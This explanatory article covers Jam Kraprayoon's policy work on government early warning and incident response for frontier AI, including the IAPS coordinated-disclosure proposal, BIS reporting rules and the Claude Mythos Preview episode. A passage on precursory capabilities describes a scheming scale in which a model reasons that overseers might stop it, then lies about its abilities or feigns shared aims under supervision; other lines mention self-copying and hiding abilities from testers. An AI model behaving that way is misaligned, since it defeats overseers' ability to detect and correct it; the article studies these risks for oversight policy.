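# Jam Kraprayoon on government oversight and incident response for frontier AI

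## Kraprayoon's earlier work and the US reporting system before his 2024 proposal

Jam Kraprayoon is a senior researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank. He writes about how governments should oversee frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and how they should respond when such a model becomes dangerous. Companies learn much of what a new model can do only by testing it. Tests sometimes reveal a dual-use capability, one that could seriously threaten security or public safety and may also help defenders. The usual example is finding unknown software flaws, which criminals can exploit and the software's maker can repair. Since 2024, Kraprayoon has argued that governments need early warning of these capabilities, that agencies should know beforehand which of them will respond, and that defenders should prepare before an emergency.

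Nearly all of Kraprayoon's AI proposals have co-authors. IAPS's publications page lists Kraprayoon, Joe O'Brien and Shaun Ee as authors of the policy memo on the early warning system, and Kraprayoon and Bill Anderson-Samways as authors of a memo on the UK's AI assurance industry. The positions in each document belong to all its co-authors, and outsiders cannot tell which parts he contributed.

### Career and early writing

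Kraprayoon studied politics, earning an undergraduate degree in government from the London School of Economics and an MPhil from Oxford. According to Lawfare's author profile, *Jam Kraprayoon*, he was a program officer at the Asian Productivity Organization, an intergovernmental body that promotes economic productivity, then a manager at the Effective Institutions Project, which looks for ways to improve important institutions, and a fellow at the Federation of American Scientists. He also worked at Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises philanthropic funders, as a research fellow and later an associate researcher. At IAPS he is on the Frontier Security team and focuses on AI agents and advanced cyber capabilities.

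His posts on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, are about pandemics and date mostly from his time at Rethink Priorities. One, which Rethink Priorities' *Publications* page describes as the product of his fellowship, reported on four online surveys from late 2022 that asked whether Americans support germicidal ultraviolet light as a defence against disease. Most respondents supported the technology after reading a description of it, and their main worry was that it needed more testing. Some researchers in the field had feared that the term "UV" would put people off, so one survey replaced it with terms such as "low wavelength light", but this made little difference.

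As of December 2025, Kraprayoon's forum profile showed four comments. Two were about fellowships at the Effective Institutions Project, and one explained the survey's wording. In the fourth, he was recruiting founders for new projects at Rethink Priorities and said some would probably deal with AI safety. None of his known posts or comments on the forum is about AI incidents, and a search by name finds nothing later.

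### The air safety report

The longest of his forum pieces is Kraprayoon and colleagues' *Air Safety to Combat Global Catastrophic Biorisks* (2022), a joint project of Rethink Priorities and 1Day Sooner, a health advocacy group. Its headline estimate was that mass deployment of ventilation, filters and germicidal light would cut transmission of a measles-like pathogen by 68%. 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities reached the number by multiplying three assumptions. They supposed that 95% of transmission happens indoors, that 80% happens in public spaces such as offices and schools, and that ideal use of the technology would prevent 90% of it there:

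0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.68

They called the calculation "extremely rough", and a 68% cut would not be enough to stop a disease as contagious as measles. Epidemiologists describe how contagious a disease is by R0, the average number of people one case infects, and an outbreak shrinks when that number falls below 1. They put measles at about 20, so a 68% cut would leave it a little above 6, and the disease would still spread fast. They set a target of 98%, which would bring measles down to 0.4. They reasoned that the effects of different measures multiply, since each acts on whatever the others let through, so they measured progress in logarithms: ln(1 − 0.68) ÷ ln(1 − 0.98) comes to about 0.29. By that measure, clean air would supply about 29% of the reduction needed, and protective equipment and other measures would have to supply the rest.

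After five outside experts had reviewed the work, Rethink Priorities' revised *Air Safety to Combat Global Catastrophic Biorisks* replaced the 68% figure with a range of 30% to 75% for respiratory illnesses in general. The median of 52.5% is simply the midpoint of that range. Its authors considered the first version "misphrased, misleading, or mathematically underspecified in several places", but kept its main conclusion. In the forum discussion below 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities' summary, a reader put the cost of one common type of ultraviolet lamp at around $100 a year for each unit of air cleaning, against the revised report's $14. The reader suspected that the lower figure relied on tests with coronaviruses, which ultraviolet light kills unusually easily. A co-author replied that the scepticism was warranted.

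The policy argument depends less on the exact percentage. US building rules on air quality mostly follow ASHRAE, the professional society of heating and air-conditioning engineers. *Air Safety to Combat Global Catastrophic Biorisks* pointed out that ASHRAE's general standards called for one or two air changes an hour in homes and offices and took no account of airborne pathogens, and that the World Health Organization's indoor air guidelines covered only chemicals. Rich countries had largely ended deaths from contaminated water and food through sanitation, and the paper called for the same for air, beginning with an ASHRAE standard against infection. It favoured "passive" measures, which protect people without asking them to do anything and work against many pathogens at once. Lamps and filters can be in place before scientists identify a new disease, and can slow its spread while a vaccine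 is developed.

They estimated that upgrading all US commercial buildings would cost about $214 billion, excluding later energy bills, and that a 1% cut in the risk of a pandemic twice as bad as COVID-19 would be worth $200 billion. On these estimates, the programme would pay for itself if it reduced that risk by slightly more than 1%. In the revised figures, the cost is $120 billion to $420 billion and each 1% cut in the risk of a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 is worth $100 billion, so the programme would need to reduce that risk by 1.2% to 4.2% to break even.

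In his later AI work, Kraprayoon also asks institutions to prepare before an emergency so that defenders gain time. He does not connect the two bodies of work himself.

### Four kinds of report

How much time defenders gain depends on what kind of notice they receive and when. A capability report is a notice, filed before any harm has occurred, that a model has a dual-use capability. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which sets out the early warning system in full, gives the example of a company that tests a model partway through training and discovers that it can find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure on its own. The company tells the government before anyone outside the company has the model.

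An incident report is a notice that an AI system has caused harm or come close to it. For example, a developer might tell a regulator that its agent has broken into someone else's network. Cybersecurity already has reporting rules. A 2022 US law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovering them.

A vulnerability report describes a weakness in a particular product that an attacker could exploit. For example, a researcher might send a developer a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. Threat information describes the attackers. It might include the internet address of a server that hackers used to try to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a standard form that companies can use to submit threat information.

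The categories have legal consequences. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a May 2026 workshop from the US standards agency NIST, separates incident reporting, a formal one-way notice to an authority, from information sharing, a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, handles vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities as information sharing and takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. The slides warn against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties, because a company will hesitate to pass on an early finding if its lawyers think the message might count as admitting to an incident.

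### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

The structure of the early warning system comes from the way the software industry handles vulnerability reports. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has long acted as a go-between in such cases. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the practice as gathering information from the people who find flaws, coordinating who learns of it, and then disclosing the flaw and its remedy to those affected, including the public. Its guide *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the work into six phases, which a flaw in hospital records software can illustrate.

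1. **Discovery.** A security researcher notices that a stranger could read patients' files through the software.
2. **Reporting.** The researcher writes to the vendor, the company that makes the software. If the vendor has no contact point or does not answer, the researcher can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC or CISA.
3. **Validation and prioritisation.** The vendor's analysts, sometimes with the coordinator, check that the flaw is real and decide how urgent it is compared with the other reports they hold.
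4. **Remediation.** The vendor writes and tests a patch. Where several vendors use the same faulty component, the coordinator keeps their work in step.
5. **Public awareness.** The vendor, the researcher and the coordinator publish advisories that describe the flaw and the fix.
6. **Deployment.** Hospitals install the patch. Until they do, their systems remain open to attack.

Publication comes before deployment because customers need a reason to install the patch. It also tells attackers where to look, so vendors and researchers often disagree about the timing. CERT/CC avoids the older phrase "responsible disclosure" because each side defines "responsible" to suit itself. Vendors call it irresponsible to publish without a patch, while researchers say the same of keeping a known flaw secret.

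Current government advice tends to favour speed. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), CISA and its US, Japanese, Dutch and British partners suggest that vendors engage with a researcher within a set time, such as two or three business days, and promise not to sue anyone who acts in good faith. They accept a period of secrecy while the vendor prepares a fix, but caution that a long one does not necessarily reduce risk. Attackers may find the same flaw independently, and every additional person who knows about it could leak it.

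*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* follows this approach only "loosely". The difference matters because a software vendor can normally remove a flaw, whereas an AI developer can restrict access to a dangerous model but cannot stop a rival from training another with the same ability. Much of the protective work must then be done by people who did not build the model, such as power grid operators or companies that make synthetic DNA.

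### Executive Order 14110 and the Bureau of Industry and Security

When Kraprayoon and his colleagues were working on their proposal, the US government already had a mandatory reporting channel for some of this information. President Biden had created it on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, still has the text of the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

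The order applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model with such capabilities met the definition even if it had safeguards.

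Until the Secretary of Commerce set other criteria, the reporting rules covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second also had to report the clusters' existence, location and total computing power. At full speed, a cluster of that capacity could perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. A compute threshold is easy to check, but it measures danger only indirectly, so a smaller model with an alarming ability could fall below it.

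A company above the threshold owed the government information of three kinds, on a continuing basis:

- its current and planned training work, including how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers play the attacker, together with whatever the company had done to reduce the risks.

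NIST had until late July 2024 to write guidance on these tests. Before then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on using software tools to influence real or virtual events, and on a model's ability to copy itself. This interim wording did not, on its face, require companies to run any tests. Only developers had to report test results, so an outside researcher who discovered something alarming in a released model had no obligation to tell the government and, according to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, no clear office to tell.

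Biden relied on the legal authority of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. Section 705 of the act allows the government to demand information from companies. Agencies had previously used it only for limited surveys of the defence industry, and *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* warned that a complex reporting duty with no end date might not survive a legal challenge.

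The Commerce Department assigned its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, to receive the reports. BIS knew the AI chip trade well and soon had experience collecting this kind of information, but sharing it was harder. A report about biological weapons, for example, is most useful to health and security officials in other departments. The 2024 paper judged that BIS was not in a position to share section 705 information among agencies on the scale that an early warning system might need. This judgement concerned BIS's capacity and does not show that BIS withheld the reports. No agency was responsible for sorting reports on all dual-use capabilities and sending each one to the officials who could act on it.

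## The 2024 proposal for an early warning system

In June 2024, Kraprayoon and his colleagues proposed an office to do that sorting. The full proposal is *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a paper by six IAPS researchers, with Joe O'Brien listed first and Kraprayoon third. They interviewed 66 experts from governments, companies, universities and think tanks, and revised the design in response to their criticisms. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) condensed the proposal into a memo to Congress for the Federation of American Scientists, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*. The memo specifies which agency should run the system, a choice the paper leaves open.

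Both texts are about giving defenders more time before criminals or hostile governments can use a new capability. That time lasts only while outsiders either do not know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it. A leak, a theft of the weights or a rival's training run can end it, so the early warning system aims to inform defenders as early as possible while keeping the information from everyone else for as long as possible.

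### Four gaps

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* identifies gaps in evaluation, reporting, coordination and defence. On evaluation, several of the experts doubted that existing tests would catch the capabilities that worried them, and tests that one company had built for its own model were often hard to run on another company's. Experts also disagreed about how capable a model must be to count as dangerous. The IAPS team did not try to solve this problem and assumed that tests would improve. The proposed system depends heavily on that assumption because it can only pass on information about capabilities that somebody has found.

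The reporting gap exists mostly because people fear the consequences of reporting. Companies worry that officials will leak their trade secrets or that a report will damage their reputation. Researchers risk breaking the law when they test models. If a model can work out classified facts about nuclear weapons, the person who prompted it may have violated the Atomic Energy Act or the Espionage Act. To confirm that a model can design an illegal drug, someone might have to make the drug. Many employees had signed non-disclosure agreements, and no law protected those who reported anyway.

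The coordination gap was at BIS, which had neither the assignment nor the staff to sort its reports for the rest of the government. The next gap was in defence, where hacking and biological weapons each had an agency with a clear mandate, but no agency was clearly responsible for a model that deceives its operators or copies itself onto other computers.

### From finder to defender

The system has three roles. A finder is whoever first notices a capability, whether a developer's staff, a contractor, a government tester or an independent researcher. The coordinator receives the report and decides who needs to see it. Defenders are those who can act on it, including government agencies, AI companies, cloud providers and firms that make synthetic DNA.

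In the main scenario of *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, the finder is an AI company that discovers its half-trained model can attack critical infrastructure on its own. The company reports this to the coordinator, who passes the report to CISA, the lead agency for cyber threats. CISA staff check the result themselves, find it alarming and take it to the National Security Council, which coordinates the federal emergency response from the White House. Meanwhile, the company tightens security around the model and limits how it will deploy it.

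Federal agencies and the company then begin the slower work of using the model to find flaws across several infrastructure sectors, so that the owners can patch them. Policymakers also require AI developers to guard against theft. A year later, a hostile state develops a model of similar ability and attacks American infrastructure, with little effect.

This illustration ends well only because the hostile state needs a full year to catch up and the utilities install their patches in that time, neither of which the coordinator controls.

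In a second scenario, academic researchers discover that a biological design tool can produce plausible viruses that DNA companies would fail to recognise, because the companies screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences. Many other groups could build a similar tool within six to twelve months. A Defense Department laboratory confirms the finding, the tool's developers may agree to check who their users are, and DNA companies work on screening that does not rely on resemblance to known sequences. Defence is harder than in the cyber scenario, where defenders can use the dangerous model to find the flaws they need to fix. Biologists have no equivalent shortcut, and new screening methods or vaccines could easily take longer than a year.

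Other responses depend on who has the report. Governments could order tests of similar models, tighten export controls or warn allies. Developers could restrict access or pause training. Cloud providers could refuse to host a model, or shut down one that was spreading like a computer worm.

Most cases would stay with the agencies. In both texts, only very severe and pressing risks, such as threats of hundreds or thousands of deaths, go to the president and the National Security Council. The death toll is only a rough guide, and CISA escalates the case in the cyber scenario without estimating deaths. For ordinary cases, the IAPS team wanted NIST to develop a common scale like the one CISA uses for software flaws, which has labels such as "Track", "Attend" and "Act". They acknowledged that people might apply the same label very differently, since one official could take "high" to mean about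 ten expected deaths and another a thousand or more.

### Reports and working groups

Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed requiring reports from the developer of any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the general threshold in Executive Order 14110. They wanted the law to let officials change the threshold. Officials might lower it to 10^25 if better algorithms produced equally capable models with less computing power, or if new "scaffolding", software that developers build around a model, brought out dangerous behaviour in models already on the market. They might raise it to 10^27 if society adapted or if models of that size proved harmless. The memo does not include the executive order's much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, so the developer of a specialised tool like the one in the biology scenario might not have to report it.

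A report would name the developer and the model and state how sensitive the information was. It would list every test for dual-use capabilities run during training and before release, with the results, and describe the developer's safeguards and its plan for responding to an incident. It would also say how much computing power the developer used, on which chips and where. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data, and training and fine-tuning methods, because officials don't need these details to know what the model can do and a thief could use them to build one. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* also proposes penalties for companies that fail to report or report inaccurately.

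Each kind of risk would have a working group of agencies, companies and outside experts, with one agency in the lead. The IAPS team tentatively suggested these leads:

- the Department of Homeland Security for chemical weapons;
- the Department of Health and Human Services for biological weapons;
- CISA for cyberattacks, and also for deception and political manipulation;
- the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, for nuclear and radiological weapons;
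- a team inside the coordinator's own office for models that act autonomously.

This arrangement is modelled on critical infrastructure protection, where the Energy Department looks after the energy sector and other departments look after theirs. The coordinator could send a report to a whole group at once, and each agency would already know its partners. No existing agency fitted the last entry, which shows how far the defence gap remained open, so the coordinator would have to lead the response as well as sort the reports.

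### The budget

The proposed budget for the first year is $8 million. Fifteen staff at $400,000 each would cost $6 million. The other $2 million would cover technology ($1.5 million), outreach ($300,000) and training ($200,000). Kraprayoon and colleagues adapted these figures from CISA's budget for managing software vulnerabilities.

The IAPS team expected between 100 and 1,000 reports a year. With 100 reports, each would cost $80,000 to process and each member of staff would handle about 7 a year. With 1,000, the cost would fall to $8,000 per report and the workload would rise to about 67 per person. The team expected most early reports to come from five to ten companies, testing roughly every quarter. If ten companies each tested for six kinds of capability four times a year and reported each result separately, they would send 240 reports, well within the range. Reports from the public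 are harder to predict, but the team expected them to be more numerous and less credible. It suggested giving known experts an electronic signature that would move their reports up the queue.

The $8 million would cover only triage and compliance work. It would not cover the government's own model tests, which Congress would fund separately under the proposal, or any action the working groups took in response.

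### Choosing a coordinator

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* recommends a coordinator with technical expertise, good relations with companies and agencies, independence and very strong security. No existing body had all four. The table combines the points for and against each candidate from the two 2024 texts.

| Candidate | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| BIS, Commerce Department | Already received capability reports; knew AI hardware and the companies that supply computing power | Lacked the staff and the assignment; shared little with other agencies |
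| US AI Safety Institute, Commerce Department | Expertise in AI safety; not a regulator, so companies might speak more freely | Public concern that its parent agency, NIST, had too little money |
| CISA, Department of Homeland Security | Long experience of sharing cyber threat information with agencies and companies | AI experts did not staff its reporting hotlines by default |
| Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, Energy Department | Access to national laboratories and secure facilities for testing | Much smaller than the other offices |
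| A body outside government, such as MITRE or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute | Might need no new law; could hire more easily | Would have to protect information important to national security |

Kraprayoon and colleagues chose BIS mainly because it was already doing part of the job and knew the industry. Congress seemed able to fix its weaknesses with money and a clear instruction. The case for BIS weakened when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which the memo had warned might happen. The memo's fallback was voluntary reporting under contracts that would limit how agencies could use the information, for example by ruling out its use in antitrust cases.

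Under the paper's proposal, the US AI Safety Institute would build up the government's ability to test models, so that officials did not have to rely on what companies told them, and would bring AI expertise to every working group. One advantage of keeping this work separate from the coordinator's is that the people checking a company's claim would not also decide where it goes. But the paper also lists the Institute as a possible coordinator. Outside researchers Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, agreed that the government needed a clearinghouse and argued that AI safety institutes should run it. The institutes did not compete with companies, in most countries had no power to punish them, and employed scientists who already tested models with Anthropic and OpenAI.

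That last point counts against BIS because, as an export control office, it could restrict the sales of a company that sends it a frank report. Legal protections would reduce the worry, but the office would still control exports.

### Objections and replies

Kraprayoon and colleagues respond to the objection that reporting would burden companies and slow innovation. They say that the duty would fall on a few large developers with the resources to comply, and that a standard form would limit the work. They add that the plan places no restrictions on how companies operate. This is true of the reporting duty itself, but the responses suggested in the longer paper include compelling developers to improve their security and adding export controls, so a report could well lead to restrictions.

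The proposal treats incident reporting as valuable but too late for the worst cases, which it aims to prevent. Others might still prefer incident reports because they describe events that have actually happened, whereas a capability report is partly a forecast. A test may show that a model can exploit a flaw in a laboratory without showing that criminals could do the same to a working power station. The plan therefore depends on its requirement that agencies verify reports, which raises the problem of the evaluation gap again.

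*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* also argues for keeping capability reports separate from other kinds of notice. In 2024 a group of senators suggested exploring an information-sharing centre for AI risks in general, modelled on those that industries run for cyber threats. The paper warns that such a centre might receive so many reports that it would be slow to notice the few describing an extreme danger.

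Kraprayoon and colleagues argue that the government should be at the centre because protecting national security is its responsibility, and because few people outside it have the necessary expertise in subjects such as biological weapons. They concede that much of the knowledge about AI is in the private sector. Industry could therefore draft the reporting standards, and an independent body could fill the role of coordinator if Congress did not create one. That body might need protection from antitrust law, since it could be passing information between competitors.

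### Would reports come early enough?

Pistillo and Stix, who worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found that developers often shared information about capabilities only when they released a model. This can leave too little time to respond, even if the model hasn't yet caused harm. They proposed that developers report "precursory" capabilities, which are simpler skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. They compared this to a burglar, who needs to be able to pick locks before robbing a vault, and needs steady hands and suitable tools before picking locks.

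The proposal's worked example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. At the harmless end of the scale, a model can reason about itself and achieve goals. It can then reason that people have power over it, and later that they might stop it if they discovered its goals. Next it can lie about its abilities or pretend to share its developers' aims, and finally it can do so under close supervision. Developers would report each step when they first saw it, and the institutes would protect the information more strictly at each later step. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) adds that a shared scale would help companies agree on when to introduce safeguards.

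The IAPS team had recognized part of this problem. Several of their interviewees warned that dangerous abilities could build up in steps too small to set off an alarm. The memo describes the first version of the system as a "fire alarm", better suited to sudden jumps in ability, which could develop into continuous monitoring once the evidence justified it. Pistillo and Stix would start closer monitoring sooner.

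The argument is strong where researchers know which skills lead to which dangers, but often they don't. The scheming scale is only an illustration, and a model might not acquire the skills in the expected order. The early steps are also so ordinary that reports about them would contain little useful information, and an office with fifteen staff would receive them all. For example, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes the hacking ability of its model Claude Mythos Preview directly to its general skill at understanding and changing complex software. The precursor was programming skill, which every leading developer was trying to improve. A report of it would have come early, but CISA could not have used it to decide when to act. Precursor reports seem most useful for narrower skills, such as hiding abilities from testers.

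### From "no immediate concern" to Claude Mythos Preview

In June 2024, Kraprayoon and colleagues wrote that, judging by tests of the most advanced models of the time, there was "no immediate concern" that the models could meaningfully help malicious actors threaten national security. They argued for a small early warning system anyway, because models had gained abilities unexpectedly before and an office takes time to build.

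That assessment was out of date in less than two years. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their systems first. By 22 May, those organisations had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, according to the company's update *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June, Anthropic began extending access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

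This is close to the paper's cyber scenario, except that the company chose most of the defenders itself. The government's part went less smoothly. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic had briefed both CISA and the Commerce Department, and Commerce's testing centre, the former AI Safety Institute, was reportedly examining the model. But in late April CISA still had no access to the model, although it was the agency that was supposed to verify the finding and lead the response. It had also lost more than a third of its workforce. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported that CISA received full access only in June, and that even then the White House had not given it clear instructions for using the model. CISA had therefore waited about two months after the warning to be able to check it. A coordinator might have noticed the problem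 sooner, but could not have solved it without the power to arrange access.

The Commerce Department's next step bears on the choice of BIS. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Export control officials thus acted alone on the kind of case that, under the 2024 proposal, several agencies would have handled together.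 The order does not show that the department punished a company for reporting early, because Anthropic had already released the newest models.

Anthropic also found that people could no longer verify, disclose and patch flaws as fast as the model discovered them, a bottleneck that gets little attention in the scenario. A single capability report can thus lead to thousands of vulnerability reports. The White House has since acted on both kinds of information. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary scheme that could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its wider release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). In July, the White House set up a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI has discovered, as Hale reported in *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026).

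## Reporting rules and incident response since the 2024 proposal

In September 2024, three months after Kraprayoon and his colleagues published their proposal, BIS proposed a rule that would have required AI companies to submit capability reports every quarter (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would have replaced a one-off mandatory survey that BIS sent companies in January, but it was never finalized. Since then the federal government has relied mainly on voluntary arrangements, while several states have passed laws that require companies to report incidents.

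### The BIS draft rule

A company would have had to email BIS each January, April, July and October if it was training a model above the executive order's general threshold of 10^26 computing operations or planned to within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would have had the same duty. The email would only have announced the activity. BIS would then have sent questions on the subjects listed in the order and given the company 30 days to answer. BIS left models trained mainly on biological data to a separate survey.

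BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, which would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year complying. It noted that virtually every model then in use fell below the threshold.

The timetable suited a survey of the industry better than a warning system. If a company answered BIS's questions on 15 May and discovered the next day that its model could attack power stations, BIS might not find out for three months. The company's next notification would be due on 15 July and its next detailed answers in mid-August. The timetable resulted partly from the rule's legal basis. The Defense Production Act lets the government study whether industry can meet national defence needs, and BIS justified most of its questions in those terms.

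### What IAPS and others asked BIS to change

IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a public comment on the draft rule, made four recommendations, all of which would have moved the rule closer to the early warning system. IAPS includes the comment among Kraprayoon's publications, although the comment's summary page lists no authors.

The first was a voluntary pathway for company staff and third parties to report. Under both the draft rule and Executive Order 14110, only companies would report, so an engineer whose managers played down a test result had no official way to tell BIS. The Future of Life Institute's *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* asked for a confidential channel for workers at covered companies. A channel alone would not have protected employees who had signed non-disclosure agreements.

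IAPS's second recommendation was that BIS be able to request reports outside the quarterly schedule, so that it would learn of sudden breakthroughs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, also wanted extra reports on significant unexpected developments. Its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) suggested matching the regular schedule to the usual length of a large training run.

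The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted one report a year instead of four. It divided BIS's 5,000 hours by 15 companies to get 333 hours each, which it said its members considered too low because the answers would need work from computing, testing, sales forecasting and legal teams. The Chamber called 333 hours the maximum that BIS had in mind, but the figure rises if fewer companies are covered, reaching 1,000 hours each with five companies.

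The Chamber's demand can be reconciled with the other two, because the Chamber objected to the cost of routine paperwork, and a company would file an urgent report only when something urgent came up. BIS could have accepted annual reports on computing clusters and training plans in return for prompt notice of dangerous capabilities. Annual reports alone would have been nearly useless as a warning.

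Third, IAPS asked BIS to bring companies, researchers and other groups together to write the reporting standards and keep them current. These groups would also have needed to settle the reporting threshold. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, argued in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) that BIS should set the threshold by a model's performance instead of by computing power. It also objected that open-source projects often have no clear owner who could report on the security of the weights.

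A performance threshold could catch small but dangerous models. However, a company knows before training starts how much computing power it will use, but it learns how the model performs only by testing it, and in 2024 there was little agreement on which tests to use. A company that tested its model poorly could also conclude it had nothing to report. As a compromise, MIRI favored keeping the compute threshold but updating it regularly, which was close to the 2024 memo's position.

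IAPS's last recommendation was that BIS set clear criteria for sharing the reports with other bodies. It suggested tagging groups of reports so that they could go to particular recipients for a set period. More ambitiously, BIS could take on the coordinator's role from the 2024 proposal. The law was an obstacle, because the Defense Production Act forbids BIS to publish or disclose what it collects unless the president finds that withholding it would harm national defence. The Chamber wanted the reports kept confidential and exempt from freedom of information requests, while MIRI proposed several levels of confidentiality. MIRI's approach seems better, since a report can be closed to the public and still reach the health officials who need it.

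### The role of outside evaluators

Two of the four recommendations gave outsiders a part in the process, which Kraprayoon had argued for before. In *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, submitted in February, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) told NIST that outside evaluators need access, independence, expertise and resources. Ordinary commercial access to a model may not be enough, so they suggested research interfaces that would let evaluators fine-tune it, for example. To be independent, evaluators should have a say in the methods and scope of their tests and ideally be accountable to a separate authority. As a rough guide to the time needed, they noted that GPT-4 was evaluated for six months before release.

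An outside evaluator can check a developer's claim and may find something the developer missed, which would help close the evaluation gap. Independence is the hardest of the four conditions to meet because the developer usually controls access to the model and often pays for the evaluation. Ee and colleagues acknowledged this problem and suggested that public funding or publicly provided computing power could ease it.

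IAPS also commented on the US AI Safety Institute's draft guidance on how developers can prevent misuse of their models, and this comment is also listed among Kraprayoon's publications. IAPS recommended arranging the guidance by the stages of a model's life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. It said developers should test a model both alone and with the tools and software that users might attach to it, since these can make it much more capable. It also wanted wider use of red teams, more detail on model theft, and more on collecting and publishing information about misuse. Its proposal most relevant to incidents was to separate "collecting information" about misuse from "responding to misuse", which the draft had treated as one objective. The Institute issued a second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), in January 2025.

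In *Assuring growth*, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024) proposed a three-year path to mandatory safety standards in Britain, with £10 million in seed grants and £50 million in prizes and similar rewards for companies that develop tools to test and secure AI. They called the reporting rules in Executive Order 14110 a good start but insufficient, and compared them to a climate policy that only required companies to report their emissions.

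### The end of federal mandatory reporting

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. The revocation left the Defense Production Act in place but ended the instruction to collect these reports. Without that instruction, BIS had no mandate to finish the rule, and developers had no continuing federal duty to report their test results. The 2024 memo had warned of this outcome.

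The remaining reporting arrangements were voluntary. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers from the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, found that voluntary sharing between AI companies and the government already faced hurdles. They expected it to become less adequate as companies had more to lose from openness. They wanted the White House science office and other agencies to have a plan for mandatory reporting ready in case the voluntary approach failed, and they also wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers.

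In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main point of contact for voluntary testing. It continued to evaluate models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In March, IAPS had told the White House that it could restructure, move or replace the Institute as long as some federal body continued its work. Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien, Kraprayoon's co-authors on the memo, noted in July that CAISI's existence had been in doubt until about six weeks before, and that Congress had not yet secured it in law. A later administration could therefore close it without going through Congress.

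### The 2025 AI Action Plan

IAPS made the March suggestion in its comment on the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI policy statement. The institute's web page for the comment, *Shaping America's AI Future*, lists Kraprayoon as one of nine contributors.

IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) kept much of the early warning system but presented it differently. IAPS asked the White House to state which agency leads on each AI problem and to name one contact for companies that volunteer their models for testing. Agency leads would coordinate the response when testing revealed a capability that mattered for national security. A Rapid Emerging Assessment Council for Threats, or REACT, would bring together experts from government, industry and universities at short notice to assess a sudden danger. IAPS also wanted guidance that protected outside testers acting in good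 faith from liability.

It did not ask for a law requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities, the main proposal in the 2024 memo. This may have been a judgement about what the new administration would accept. Agencies would know how to handle a report, but they would depend on companies choosing to submit one.

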